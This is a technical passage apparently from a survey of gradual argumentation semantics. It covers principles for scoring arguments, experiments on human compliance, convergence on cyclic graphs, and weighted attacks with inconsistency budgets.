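The max-based rule replaces the sum in the h-categorizer with the strength of the strongest attacker. The card-based rule divides the base score by 1 plus the number of attackers plus their average strength. Since that average never exceeds 1, an extra attacker outweighs any difference in average strength.

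Quality precedence and cardinality precedence conflict under any rule that leaves both p and q with a strength above 0. Amgoud and colleagues state that the two principles are incompatible, but there is an exception. Each principle applies only if a particular one of the two arguments has a strength above 0, so a rule that sends every attacked argument to 0 satisfies both trivially.

Quality precedence can also rule out reinforcement. Amgoud and colleagues show that no rule satisfies both along with resilience and four of the basic principles. Together, the two would rank arguments by their strongest attacker and use weaker attackers to break ties, but a single number can't represent such a ranking. Suppose two arguments have a base score of 1 and a strongest attacker of strength m, and one has a second attacker of strength m/2 while the other has a second attacker of strength m/3. By reinforcement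 their strengths differ, which leaves a gap between them. Every m between 0 and 1 produces such a gap, and by quality precedence the gaps for different values of m never overlap. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so the gaps can't all fit. The max-based rule avoids this conflict because it ignores every attacker but the strongest, so no argument can lose more than half its base score under it.

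### Two broad principles behind the list

By the late 2010s the literature contained dozens of such properties, many expressing the same idea in different notation. Baroni, Rago and Toni sorted them into groups in their 2018 paper and extended the work in 2019. They proved that the groups all follow from two principles, balance and monotonicity, each with a strict and a non-strict form.

Rapberger, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation*, give a version of the two for modular semantics. Balance means that the aggregate is 0 whenever the attackers and the supporters have the same strengths, leaving out zeros, and that an aggregate of 0 leaves the base score unchanged. Monotonicity rests on a comparison between sets. One set dominates another if one can pair every argument of positive strength in the second with a different argument in the first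 that is at least as strong. If the attackers dominate the supporters, the strength can't exceed the base score, and if the supporters dominate, it can't fall below it. Replacing the attackers with a set that dominates them never raises the aggregate, and doing so with the supporters never lowers it. (The paper's appendix prints these last two inequalities the wrong way round.)

Several earlier principles now follow directly. An argument with no neighbours keeps its base score because the two sets being compared are both empty, and so equal. A neighbour of strength 0 has no effect because the comparison leaves out zeros.

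Dominance also explains why sensible rules can give different results. Neither side dominates when one attacker of strength 0.9 faces five supporters of strength 0.3, because the supporters are more numerous but each is weaker than the attacker. Balance and monotonicity therefore don't constrain whether the claim's strength rises or falls, and they don't constrain the choice between p and q either.

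All seven rules in the next table satisfy anonymity, independence, directionality and stability. The results for the attack-only rules come from Amgoud and colleagues. The results on duality and open-mindedness for three of the bipolar rules come from Potyka. The other results follow from the formulas. The entries for the bipolar rules apply to targets whose base score is strictly between 0 and 1.

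| Semantics | Reinforcement | Resilience | Duality | Open-minded | Strong or many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-based | no | yes | attacks only | no | quality |
| Card-based | yes | yes | attacks only | towards 0 | number |
| h-categorizer | yes | yes | attacks only | towards 0 | compensation |
| DF-QuAD | yes* | no* | yes | yes | compensation |
| Euler-based | yes | yes | no | no | compensation |
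| Quadratic energy | yes | yes | yes | yes | compensation |
| MLP-based | yes | yes | yes | yes | compensation |

Both asterisks concern attackers or supporters with a strength of exactly 1. In DF-QuAD, one such attacker brings the attackers' combined strength to its maximum, so strengthening a second attacker changes nothing, even when a supporter keeps the target's strength above 0. If every base score in an acyclic graph lies strictly between 0 and 1, DF-QuAD satisfies reinforcement and never reduces an argument's strength to 0.

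### What justifies a principle

According to Cramer and van der Torre, we can find out which semantics matches rational judgement by arguing for principles directly or by running experiments on how people judge arguments.

A direct argument is more convincing for some principles than for others. Mossakowski and Neuhaus call some characteristics essential, such as neutrality, because any well-behaved semantics should have them. Others, such as anonymity, are structural, and the rest are optional and depend on philosophical choices. This division is reasonable, but the case for an optional principle is often a single example that suits it. The previous section's examples of the Fields medallist and the YouTubers are both convincing, yet they support opposite conclusions.

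Experiments could help here, and the most detailed one on graded principles is by Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022), in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*. They recruited 98 master's students in Belgrade with no background in computer science or argumentation theory. After a short tutorial, each student did 16 tasks with two to four arguments and rated every argument from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong). By random assignment, 57 students saw the text together with its attack graph and 41 saw only the text. (The paper's tables swap these group sizes, but the percentages fit this reading.)

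The tasks had no base scores, so the principles take a simpler form. Void precedence means every unattacked argument is stronger than every attacked one, and maximality means an unattacked argument gets the top rating of 4. The study tested anonymity within a task, using two arguments in matching positions in one graph, and between tasks, using two graphs with the same shape but different content.

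| Principle | Average compliance, text only | With graph |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 73% | 89% |
| Anonymity within a task | 72% | 91% |
| Void precedence | 47% | 73% |
| Maximality | 39% | 57% |
| Anonymity between tasks | 25% | 64% |

The group with graphs did better on all 44 items, and the difference was statistically significant on 27 of them. Students largely followed the independence principle even without a graph. In one task, two witnesses disagree about whether Lady Gaga's dress was green or red. Over 90 per cent of students in both groups kept their ranking of the two when the researchers added arguments about a neuroscience award.

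The low figures for maximality are better explained by the missing base scores than by human error. In the task with the worst results, only 12 per cent of the text group and 21 per cent of the graph group gave both unattacked arguments the top rating. One of those arguments was that tennis's governing body should give more money to young players. Vesic and colleagues suggest that people may not fully agree with a statement even when nobody has attacked it. In a weighted graph, such a statement would have a base score below 1, and stability would keep its strength equal to that score. The same explanation applies to anonymity between tasks, since two historians quarrelling about a painter's wife needn't be as credible as two detectives quarrelling about a murder weapon.

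A larger study did not find the benefit of graphs. In *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered online experiment with 1,048 people from Britain and the United States. Each person rated one chain of three arguments from 1 to 5, with or without the graph. In the neutral version, argument A is that it won't rain today, B is that the clouds mean it will, and C is that these are cumulus clouds, which don't produce rain. Another version used claims about natural and lab-produced water, to provoke a bias towards natural things.

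Between 44 and 70 per cent of people, depending on the group, gave ratings that satisfied void precedence, and the biased content cut the odds of compliance by 71 per cent. Only 10 to 17 per cent satisfied simple reinstatement. This principle requires that A, which C defends, end up stronger than B and no stronger than C. The graph made no significant difference to compliance with either principle. A programming error left the four groups unequal in size, from 116 people to 400, and each person saw only one scenario. Petrović and colleagues also point out that their participants had no tutorial, unlike the students in Belgrade.

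On average, people rated C highest, B second and A lowest. This doesn't necessarily count against gradual semantics, under which C should restore some of A's strength, because A is a bare assertion and B comes with a reason, so their base scores probably differ. In the neutral group without a graph, the averages were 4.14 for C, 3.16 for B and 2.30 for A. Rescaled linearly to run from 0 to 1, these become 0.79, 0.54 and 0.33. The h-categorizer reproduces them if B's base score is 0.96 and A's is 0.50. DF-QuAD can't, because an attacker with a strength of 0.79 would leave B with at most 0.22. This is a rough calculation on group averages, and people may have rated each sentence by itself without considering attacks. Separating these explanations would require measuring each argument's rating before the others appear. Iyad Rahwan and co-authors did this for A in 2010 by introducing the arguments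 one at a time. The defence only partly restored A's rating, which fits a gradual rule better than Dung's labels.

The journal article *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2026) reports a second study alongside the first Belgrade experiment. Graphs again improved compliance with the original principles but not with newly added ones, including simple reinstatement. A brief tutorial improved compliance with several principles, and so did having participants draw the graph themselves when they hadn't seen one.

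Older experiments also found that people only partly follow the formal theory. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren found in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans* that people's judgements of arguments in plain English matched the theory in most cases, with some significant exceptions. Participants in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) had little difficulty seeing which statements in a dialogue were related, but had more difficulty identifying the kind of relation. If people disagree about whether a relation is an attack or a support, we can't learn much from their ratings about the rule a semantics applies to it.

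These experiments are evidence about what an unaided judge is likely to do, but they can't settle which principles are right. A principle that most people violate may still be a good one, as with the rules of probability, and some of the violations disappeared when people saw a picture.

### Principles for judging a debate

Debaters choose their arguments to win, so it is useful to ask what they could gain if a rule violated a given principle. Without independence and directionality, a debater could raise a claim's score by adding arguments elsewhere in the graph, as is possible under the counting semantics. Without monotony, a debater might do better by withholding a sound objection or by attacking their own side. Stability keeps an unanswered claim at the score the judge gave it. Few people dispute these principles or neutrality, and every rule in the comparison table satisfies them.

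Duality matters because a debate can often be about either a claim or its negation. Suppose the arguments against a claim have a total strength of 2, there are none for it, and its base score is 0.5. The Euler-based rule gives the claim 0.30, which suggests 0.70 for its negation. If the debate is about the negation instead, the same arguments become supporters and the rule gives it 0.84. A judge who accepts anything above 0.75 would accept the negation in the second debate but not in the first, purely because of the wording. Without open-mindedness, a high enough base score can determine the verdict regardless of the arguments.

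Reinstatement matters whenever a person scores the arguments. An honest debater who answers a bad objection needs the judge to restore the original claim's credit, but participants in the online experiment rated the defended claim lower on average than the objection. Computing strengths from a graph would restore some of that credit automatically, if the base scores are reasonable.

Whether a semantics should satisfy resilience depends on the subject of the debate. In a dispute about evidence, it is sensible to leave every argument some strength, but if a debater shows that a count of primes is wrong, the claim's strength should drop to 0.

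The choice between quality and number also depends on the subject, though cardinality precedence looks unsuitable for almost any debate. Under the card-based rule, one attacker of full strength lowers an argument from 1 to 0.33, while ten attackers of strength 0.01 together lower it to 0.09. Quality precedence removes the incentive to pile up trivial objections, but it also ignores the second-strongest objection, even one that rests on separate evidence. Most rules for debates therefore allow compensation, in which enough weak arguments can match a strong one, but the principle does not specify how many are needed.

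## Cyclic graphs: when strengths settle

On a graph without cycles, a gradual semantics can compute the arguments' strengths in one pass from the leaves to the root. If a and b attack each other, neither can come first, because each argument's strength depends on the other's.

### Where cycles come from

A debate recorded as a tree has no cycles, because each arrow points from a statement to the earlier one it replies to. Cycles can appear when the nodes stand for claims instead of turns. If two witnesses call each other liars, their claims attack each other. Potyka's example is an investor deciding whether to buy or sell a company's shares. The two options attack each other, so confidence in one lowers confidence in the other. Reusing a claim can also create a cycle. If a debater supports p with q and later supports q with p, the tree contains p twice, but a modeller who merges the two copies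 gets a cycle of support.

*Safety, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues* (2026) considers only acyclic graphs because strengths on cyclic ones may be undefined. It describes this restriction to acyclic graphs as a common assumption.

On a cyclic graph, a semantics gives one equation for each argument, and the strengths must satisfy all the equations at once. Strengths that do so are called a fixed point, because applying the rule to them changes nothing. The usual way to look for one is to start every argument at its base score and repeatedly compute new strengths for all of them from the old ones. Mossakowski and Neuhaus proved that if the strengths converge to limiting values, those values are a fixed point. If they don't converge, the semantics leaves them undefined, even where a fixed point exists.

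### Two arguments that attack each other

Suppose a and b attack each other and both have a base score of 1. Under the h-categorizer, each argument's new strength is 1/(1 + s), where s is the other's old strength. Both strengths start at 1, then become 1/2, 2/3 and so on. They approach about 0.618, alternating above and below it. This limit is the only fixed point, the positive solution of x(1 + x) = 1. The final target in a chain of attacks goes through the same values as the chain gets longer.

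Under DF-QuAD, each argument's new strength is 1 minus the other's old strength. Both arguments start at 1, drop to 0, return to 1 and keep alternating forever. Every pair of strengths that sums to 1 is a fixed point, including (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), because x = 1 − y and y = 1 − x are the same equation. The iteration never reaches any of these points.

With base scores of 0.9, the strengths of both arguments swing less at each step (0.9, 0.09, 0.82, 0.16 and so on) and settle near 0.47, which is now the only fixed point. Each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance, so the strengths take 36 steps to come within 0.01 of the fixed point. With base scores of 0.99, they take 388 steps to come that close to theirs.

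If two debaters keep repeating their rebuttals and each repetition gets its own node, the debate tree is a chain that produces the same sequences. The last speaker then wins under DF-QuAD with base scores of 1, as under Dung's labels.

### Convergence theorems

Rules like the h-categorizer always converge on graphs that contain only attacks. *Abstract Weighted Based Gradual Semantics in Argumentation Theory* (Libman, Oren and Yun, 2024) proves that each rule in a large family of this kind has exactly one fixed point on every such graph and reaches it from any starting values. The family includes the max-based and card-based rules. Stronger attackers weaken their targets, so the values alternately overshoot and undershoot the fixed point, but dividing by 1 plus the attack shrinks these swings toward zero.

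Convergence is harder to guarantee when arguments can support each other as well as attack. Mossakowski and Neuhaus call a modular semantics well-behaved if it meets their essential principles. They proved that every well-behaved semantics converges on all acyclic graphs, because an argument's strength stops changing once the iteration has run for as many steps as the longest path leading to it. They also proved that no well-behaved semantics that aggregates by summing converges on every graph.

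For any given sum-based rule, the proof of the second result constructs a graph on which the strengths never settle. The graph has two groups of arguments, equal in size, one with a higher base score than the other. Every argument attacks all members of its own group, including itself, and supports all members of the other group. In the first step, the stronger group loses strength and the weaker one gains. For any sum-based rule, the groups can be made large enough that the weaker group catches up or overtakes, and from then on the strengths swing back and forth indefinitely.

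Potyka ran the smallest version, with one argument starting at 0.9 and one at 0.1. Under quadratic energy, the first argument's strength ends up alternating between about 0.89 and 0.56. The theorem doesn't cover DF-QuAD, because DF-QuAD multiplies instead of adding. With one attacker and one supporter, however, its aggregate is the supporter's strength minus the attacker's, just as it would be with a sum. Under DF-QuAD, the first argument's strength goes from 0.9 to 0.18, 0.96, 0.06 and 0.99, and the swings approach the full range from 0 to 1.

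Potyka also gave a condition that rules such behaviour out. Let d be the number of arrows into an argument and m the steepest slope of its influence function, meaning the most its strength can change per unit of change in the aggregate. If the aggregate is a sum or a product and no strength changes by more than ε, the aggregate changes by at most d·ε and the argument's next strength by at most d·m·ε. Let λ be the largest value of d·m in the graph. If λ is below 1, each step multiplies the largest difference between any two sets of strengths by at most λ. The update rule is then a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, and the iteration converges to it from any start.

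The condition also bounds the running time. The strengths are within ε of the fixed point after more than log ε / log λ steps, however many arguments the graph has. In the mutual attack under DF-QuAD, d is 1 and m is the larger of the base score and 1 minus the base score. With base scores of 0.9, λ is 0.9 and the formula guarantees an error below 0.01 after 44 steps, though 36 are enough in practice. With base scores of 1, λ is 1 and the guarantee no longer applies, since the strengths alternate between 0 and 1 without converging.

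For the MLP-based rule, λ is the product of the largest edge weight and the largest number of incoming arrows, divided by 4. The formula implies that larger weights and more arrows increase the number of steps needed, although Potyka remarks that they reduce it. For an error of 0.01, the formula gives 4 steps when the product is 1 and 182 steps when the product is 3.9.

The next table shows how many incoming edges an argument can have before convergence is no longer guaranteed, and the smallest number in the known examples of divergence. All edges have weight 1.

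| Semantics | Convergence proved up to | Known divergence at |
|---|---|---|
| h-categorizer, attacks only | any number | none |
| Euler-based | 4 | 6 |
| MLP-based | 3 | 6 |
| Quadratic energy | 1 | 2 |
| DF-QuAD, base scores strictly between 0 and 1 | 1 | 2 |

These limits are low for a debate, where a central claim may easily have five supporters. But the condition is only sufficient, and many graphs that violate it still converge.

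Recent work again combines narrow theorems with encouraging experiments. In 2025, Rapberger and colleagues extended the contraction condition to assumption-based argumentation, in which several assumptions can jointly attack or support another. On synthetic examples, their rules converged in 90 per cent of scenarios. An existing semantics, applied after translating the same examples into a QBAF, converged in about 70 per cent.

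Alfano and colleagues proved in 2026 that a smoothed version of their drl rule converges if γ, the weight of other arguments relative to the base score, is below 2/(3d), where d is now the largest number of arrows into any one argument. For the variant that divides by the larger side, the limit is 1/d. Every cyclic graph has a d of at least 1, so the theorem covers no cyclic graph at the default γ of 1. Support for that setting comes from experiments, in which the new rules converged on at least 95 per cent of 3,000 benchmark graphs with 100 to 3,000 arguments each.

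Another theorem in the same paper states, incorrectly, that smoothed drl converges for every γ if each argument belongs to at most one cycle. As a counterexample, suppose two arguments with base scores of 0.5 attack each other and γ is 3. Each new strength is 0.5 minus 1.5 times the other's old strength, with negative results replaced by 0. Both strengths start at 0.5 and keep alternating between 0.5 and 0, and the smoothing changes these values negligibly.

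### What a guarantee costs

A flat influence function makes convergence easy to guarantee, but it also keeps strengths near their base scores. In Potyka's formula, a strength can differ from its base score by at most the function's slope m times the largest possible aggregate. In the extreme case, a rule that ignores all attackers and supporters converges on every graph but is useless.

Mossakowski and Neuhaus found bipolar rules that converge on every graph. They converge because they use only the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter and keep the slope below 1/2. Potyka's formula then implies that, on a scale from 0 to 1, no argument's strength can change by 0.5 or more. Such rules violate open-mindedness, the principle that enough evidence can bring any argument's strength close to 0 or 1.

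Dividing the aggregate by a large enough constant κ also guarantees convergence, but it weakens the effect of attacks and supports, more under some rules than others. If arguments have up to five incoming arrows, DF-QuAD with κ = 5 is sure to converge when all base scores lie strictly between 0 and 1. But an argument that starts at 0.9 can never fall below 0.72, even if all five arrows are attacks of nearly full strength. For quadratic energy, Mossakowski and Neuhaus calculated a maximum slope of 0.65, so a κ of 3.3 is enough, and five such attacks can still lower an argument's strength from 0.9 to 0.27.

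Potyka observed that all known convergence guarantees for cyclic bipolar graphs came with this limitation. Other gradual semantics can converge without it. The h-categorizer always converges, yet enough attackers can bring any argument's strength arbitrarily close to 0.

### Smaller steps

Divergence often comes from steps that are too large. Two arguments that attack each other at full strength both react to the same old values, and both overreact. Potyka's remedy is to let the strengths change continuously. If fᵢ(σ) is the strength that the rule prescribes for argument i given the current strengths σ, then

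dσᵢ/dt = fᵢ(σ) − σᵢ

with every argument starting at its base score. Each strength drifts towards its prescribed value, quickly when it is far away and slowly when it is close. The ordinary iteration is a crude approximation of this process that always moves the whole way at once.

In the graph with base scores of 0.9 and 0.1, DF-QuAD still diverges if each step moves 90 or 80 per cent of the way to the newly computed strengths, but at 50 per cent it converges to 0.64 and 0.36. In the mutual attack with base scores of 1, the strengths of both arguments fall smoothly from 1 to 0.5.

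Potyka proved that the equation always has exactly one solution, that any limit the solution reaches is a fixed point of the original rule, and that on acyclic graphs it gives the same strengths as the single pass. It was not known whether the solution always converges on cyclic graphs. Nobody had found a counterexample by the time of the 2018 report, and in experiments on cyclic graphs with thousands of arguments, the solutions converged quickly.

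Continuous time makes the known examples of divergence converge, but it does not guarantee convergence in general. One counterexample has 30 arguments in three groups of ten, with base scores of 0.990, 0.993 and 0.995. Every member of the first group attacks every member of the second, the second group attacks the third in the same way, and the third attacks the first. Under the continuous MLP-based rule, the groups' strengths rise and fall in turn forever. When the first group is strong, it weakens the second, which lets the third recover and weaken the first. There is a fixed point with all strengths near 0.5, but it is unstable, so any small departure from it grows.

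### Whether a settled value is a verdict

Strengths can converge to values that the evidence doesn't determine, because some graphs have more than one fixed point. *A note on the uniqueness of models in social abstract argumentation* (Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues, 2017) studies a rule for online debates that sets base scores by votes and otherwise works like DF-QuAD without supporters. Earlier researchers had conjectured that this rule always has exactly one fixed point. The note proves the conjecture for up to three arguments and refutes it for four.

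In the counterexample, the four arguments a, b, c and d are at the corners of a square, and neighbours attack each other. Each has a base score of 0.909. The graph has three fixed points: all four arguments have a strength of 0.366, a and c have 0.889 while b and d have 0.011, or the reverse. The ordinary iteration reaches none of them, because all four strengths keep jumping together between about 0.89 and 0.01.

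The continuous version does settle, at 0.366 for all four arguments if their base scores are exactly equal. But that fixed point is unstable, and raising a's base score by 0.001 sends a and c to about 0.89 and b and d to about 0.01. A judge who saw only the final numbers would think that a and c had won decisively, although one extra vote among thousands might have reversed the outcome. Dung's grounded labels describe the dispute more fairly by leaving all four arguments undecided. When a graph has several fixed points, like this one, it is more honest to report that the arguments support two coherent positions and to show the base scores beside them.

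One can force uniqueness by dividing every base score by the number of arguments, computing the strengths, and multiplying the results by that number. Amgoud and colleagues show that unrelated arguments can then change how two arguments rank. In a graph of six arguments, a scores 0.707 and f scores 0.706. Adding 1,000 unrelated arguments raises a to 0.907 and f to 0.970, which reverses their ranking.

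Even a unique fixed point can mislead. If two arguments with base scores of 0.999 and 0.99 attack each other, DF-QuAD settles on 0.91 for the first and 0.09 for the second. The 0.009 difference in base scores decides the outcome, though few judges could defend so fine a distinction. The h-categorizer gives 0.62 and 0.61 for the same pair.

Loops of support are worse. Suppose p and q support each other, each with a base score of 0.01 and no other evidence. At every step, DF-QuAD sets each claim's strength to the other's strength plus 1 per cent of the gap between that strength and 1. The only fixed point is 1 for both, so two claims that almost nobody believes become certain because each supports the other. Under quadratic energy and the MLP-based rule, both stay near 0.01. Scoring the debate as a tree limits this effect, since each citation then counts only as often as a debater makes it.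 In a merged graph, the modeller can leave out the arrow from q to p if the case for q rests on p, because q is then not independent evidence for p.

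## Weighted attacks and the budget for ignoring them

Another family of methods keeps Dung's verdicts and puts numbers on the attacks, instead of computing a strength for every argument. The weight of an attack represents how much is given up by ignoring it, and one can work out which arguments are accepted under Dung's theory when some of the attacks are ignored.

### Deleting attacks within a budget

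The method comes from *Inconsistency Tolerance in Weighted Argument Systems* (Dunne, Hunter and colleagues, 2009). A weighted argument system is a triple ⟨X, A, w⟩, where X is a set of arguments and A a set of attacks between them, as in Dung's framework, and w gives each attack a positive weight. The inconsistency budget β ≥ 0 is the total weight of attacks that one is willing to ignore. Weights must be positive because an opponent could discard an attack of weight 0 without using any of the budget. Applying the budget takes three steps.

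1. Choose any set of attacks whose weights add up to at most β.
2. Delete those attacks from the graph.
3. Compute the grounded extension of the remaining graph, meaning the arguments that the grounded rule labels "in".

Each set of arguments that can result from ignoring attacks within the budget β is a β-grounded extension. With a budget of 0, no attack can be ignored, so the only result is Dung's grounded extension.

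Their opening example has two arguments about buying a house. The first is that the family should buy it because it is affordable, large and well placed. The second is that they should not, because it has subsidence that would cost too much to fix. The arguments attack each other, and the grounded rule accepts neither. But the subsidence argument is clearly the stronger attacker. Suppose its attack weighs 9 and the opposing attack weighs 2. A budget of 2 is enough to delete the lighter attack and accept "don't buy". Accepting "buy" takes a budget of 9, and with a budget of 11 both attacks can be deleted and both conclusions accepted.

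Grounded extensions are no longer unique because each choice of deletions leaves a different graph with its own grounded extension. With a budget of 9, the house example has three: the empty set, "don't buy" alone and "buy" alone. An argument can therefore belong to some β-grounded extensions but not all. As β grows, more arguments belong to at least one extension and fewer belong to every extension, since deleting nothing is always an option.

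Claims can be ranked by the smallest budget at which they belong to some β-grounded extension, with smaller budgets ranking higher. Here "don't buy" requires a budget of 2 and "buy" requires 9.

### The surgery example

Dunne and colleagues also apply the method to a medical decision. The first argument is that a patient needs bypass surgery now. A second argument, that the patient will die during surgery, attacks the first. Two more arguments attack the second. One is that the patient will die within a week without surgery, and the other is that the patient will have impaired heart function. The weight of each attack is the penalty if the attacking argument is true, multiplied by the probability that it is true.

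| Attacking argument | Penalty | Probability and weight | Changed probability and weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in theatre | 100 | 0.5, so 50 | 0.9, so 90 |
| Death within a week | 99.9 | 0.9, so 89.9 | 0.1, so 10 |
| Impaired heart | 5 | 1, so 5 | 1, so 5 |

With a budget of 0, the grounded rule accepts surgery, because the argument about death in theatre has attackers that nobody has answered. Rejecting surgery requires reinstating that argument by deleting both attacks on it, which have a total weight of 89.9 + 5 = 94.9. For any budget below 94.9, surgery is in every β-grounded extension. With the changed probabilities, the same attacks have a total weight of only 10 + 5 = 15, so with a budget of 15 or more, some β-grounded extension leaves surgery out.

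The threshold moves in the right direction, but it doesn't depend on the weight of the attack on surgery itself, which is 50 in the first case and 90 in the second. If that weight were 1, the thresholds would still be 94.9 and 15. At a budget of 0, surgery is still accepted in the second case, where the patient has a 90 per cent chance of dying during the operation and a 10 per cent chance of dying within a week without it. The threshold measures how much it would take to break the defence of surgery, not whether surgery is the better choice.

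### How hard the budget is to compute

A graph with 20 attacks has about a million sets of attacks that one might delete. Dunne and colleagues showed that there is probably no fast way to search these sets for arbitrary graphs.

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is an argument in some β-grounded extension? | NP-complete |
| Is it in every β-grounded extension? | co-NP-complete |
| Is β the smallest budget that admits a given set of arguments? | Dᵖ-complete |
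| How many β-grounded extensions contain a given set? | #P-complete |

A suitable set of deletions proves a "yes" to the first question, and is quick to check but may be slow to find. For the second question, such a set proves a "no". The third combines one question of each kind, because β must be enough and every smaller budget must be too small. The fourth, which offers another way to rank claims, requires counting all the solutions and is thought to be even harder.

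The journal version, Dunne and colleagues' *Weighted argument systems*, shows that the first question stays NP-complete even on graphs without cycles, where a gradual semantics needs only a single pass. Deleting one attack can help a claim along one path and hurt it along another. But the smallest budget is easy to compute if the graph has no cycles and its arguments split into two groups that attack only each other. A debate recorded as a tree of attacks always meets this condition, because each reply attacks the statement above it.

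In such a tree, an argument without attackers needs a budget of 0. For any other argument, each attacker adds either the weight of its attack or the smallest budget needed by any reply to it, whichever is lower. Suppose a claim faces an unanswered objection of weight 4 and another of weight 7. The second objection has a reply, but the reply faces an attack of weight 2. Restoring the reply takes a budget of 2, while ignoring the objection would take 7, so the claim needs a budget of 4 + 2 = 6.

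For other graphs, Dunne and colleagues translate the search for the deletions with the lowest total weight into a mixed integer linear program, a standard form for optimisation problems. The translation works on graphs without cycles but not in general. It requires every argument to be in or out, with no "undecided" option, so in the house example it would accept "buy" with a budget of 0, when the correct budget is 9. *ConArg* (2012) describes a solver that handles weighted graphs with constraint programming instead.

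### Where the weights come from

Adding weights makes sense only if they share a scale on which two attacks of weight 5 are as costly to ignore as one of weight 10. Votes can meet this condition if the same people vote on every attack. Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer option A to B, 70 prefer B to C, and 65 prefer C to A. The majorities form a cycle, so majority voting gives no winner. If each option attacks each other one with the number of voters who prefer it, freeing B from attack costs 60 + 30 = 90, while freeing A or C costs 105. The smallest useful budget therefore selects B. (The general formula that Dunne and colleagues give for this example would yield a budget of 125 and the pair B and C, but B still attacks C after the deletions it pays for.)

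Ranking attacks by strength isn't enough to set a budget, because the budget depends on sums of weights. Dunne and colleagues take an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which gives evidence from human populations more weight than animal studies when judging whether a chemical causes cancer, and animal studies more than bioassays. An attack between arguments with the same kind of evidence might weigh 100. Human evidence would attack animal studies with weight 125 and bioassays with weight 150, and the reverse attacks would weigh 75 and 50. They remark that only the relative weights matter, not the absolute numbers, but preserving the order of the weights isn't enough. Ignoring the attacks of 50 and 75 uses 125 of the budget, more than ignoring a single attack of 100. If 50 and 75 are replaced by 10 and 20, the order of the five weights is unchanged, but ignoring the same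 two attacks uses only 30. Two claims could therefore swap places in a ranking even though nobody had changed their mind about which attacks were stronger.

Weights that express degrees of belief need converting before they are added. If a weight is the probability that the target is false given that the attacker is true, two attacks of 0.6 add up to 1.2, which isn't a probability. If the attacks are independent, the chance that the target survives both is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Giving each attack a weight of −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, makes addition work, because the two weights then add up to −ln 0.16.

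### Other ways to use the weights

*Weighted Attacks in Argumentation Frameworks* (Coste-Marquis, Konieczny and colleagues, 2012) allows other functions in place of the sum. With the maximum, a budget of 5 lets us delete any number of attacks that each weigh 5 or less. The maximum needs only a ranking of the attacks, so it suits the cancer example.

They also propose setting β to the smallest budget that gives a non-empty extension. In a cycle where a attacks b with weight 3, b attacks c with 4 and c attacks a with 5, that budget is 3. Deleting the first attack leaves b unattacked, so b defeats c and a is accepted too. For a debate tree, the rule always returns 0, because a tree has at least one unanswered argument and so its grounded extension is never empty.

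*Selecting Extensions in Weighted Argumentation Frameworks*, a companion paper by the same four researchers, uses the weights to choose among the sets of arguments that Dung's theory already permits, without deleting any attacks. Its example has five such sets. Minimizing the total weight of incoming attacks selects {a, c}, with a total of 7, while minimizing the weight of the strongest incoming attack selects {b, e, g}, with a maximum of 3. Four of the five sets are selected by at least one of the paper's criteria. This method is also of little use for a debate tree, which has only one permitted set.

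Weighted defence does affect trees, because it compares the weight of the replies with the weight of the objection, which the budget does not. Under Dung's theory, any reply to an objection defends the claim, however weak the reply. Coste-Marquis and colleagues require the replies together to weigh at least as much as the objection. In the surgery example, the replies weigh 94.9 and the objection weighs 50, so surgery is accepted. With the changed probabilities, the replies weigh 15 and the objection weighs 90, so surgery is no longer accepted.

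In *A Novel Weighted Defence and Its Relaxation in Abstract Argumentation*, Bistarelli, Rossi and Santini (2017) add up the weights of all an attacker's attacks on a set of arguments. If an attacker hits one member with weight 0.5 and another with weight 0.3, and the set counterattacks with a total weight of 0.7, the defence is strong enough against each attack separately but not against their sum of 0.8. For debates, this stricter test looks worse than checking each attack separately, since an opponent could defeat a good reply by aiming the same objection at more claims.

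Bistarelli and colleagues then add two tolerances, one for conflict inside the accepted set and one for a shortfall in its defence. They tested them on 240 Amazon reviews of a child's ballet tutu, from which they extracted 44 arguments and 58 attacks by hand. They weighted each attack by the number of times the attacking argument appeared. Without weights, 256 sets of arguments were stable, meaning that they contained no conflict and attacked every argument outside them. When the researchers allowed no internal conflict, they had to accept a shortfall of 22, and 16 sets remained. When they tolerated the conflict between a single complaint about shipping rates and 25 reports of fast delivery, the shortfall fell to 7 and two sets remained.

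Weighted defence and budgets have opposite effects. Weighted defence can only remove arguments from the grounded extension. An unanswered objection still defeats its target under weighted defence, even if the objection is only that two of the 60 schools in a trial were late.

Attack weights can also be used in a gradual semantics, without a budget. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) multiplies each attacker's or supporter's strength by a weight between 0 and 1 before aggregating, for both DF-QuAD and quadratic energy. *Causal Discovery as Dialectical Aggregation* (2026) also gives arguments and attacks separate strengths, in a graph without supports. The late-scores objection can then keep a base score of 0.95 for its truth, while its attack gets a weight of 0.05 for its small effect. Under DF-QuAD, the trial's strength falls from 0.7 to 0.7 × (1 − 0.05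 × 0.95) = 0.67, compared with 0.035 if the attack had a weight of 1.

### A budget in a debate

Under the earlier weights of 1 for the late-scores objection and 10 for a charge of fabricated data, a judge with a budget of 1 can ignore the late scores and accept the trial. With a budget of 0.99, the judge cannot ignore them and so cannot accept the trial. The weights affect which attacks the judge can ignore, but every attack that remains counts fully, whatever its weight.

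A judge who expects ten minor objections might set β at 10. If the opponent makes an unanswered charge of fabrication instead, the same budget lets the judge ignore it, and the trial belongs to some β-grounded extension. Requiring the trial to be in every β-grounded extension would prevent this, but the late-score objections would then defeat the trial again, because one of those extensions comes from deleting no attacks. It would be safer to combine the two ways of adding up, with a limit on the total weight and a lower limit on any single attack. With limits of 10 and 1, the judge could ignore ten late-score objections but not the fabrication charge.

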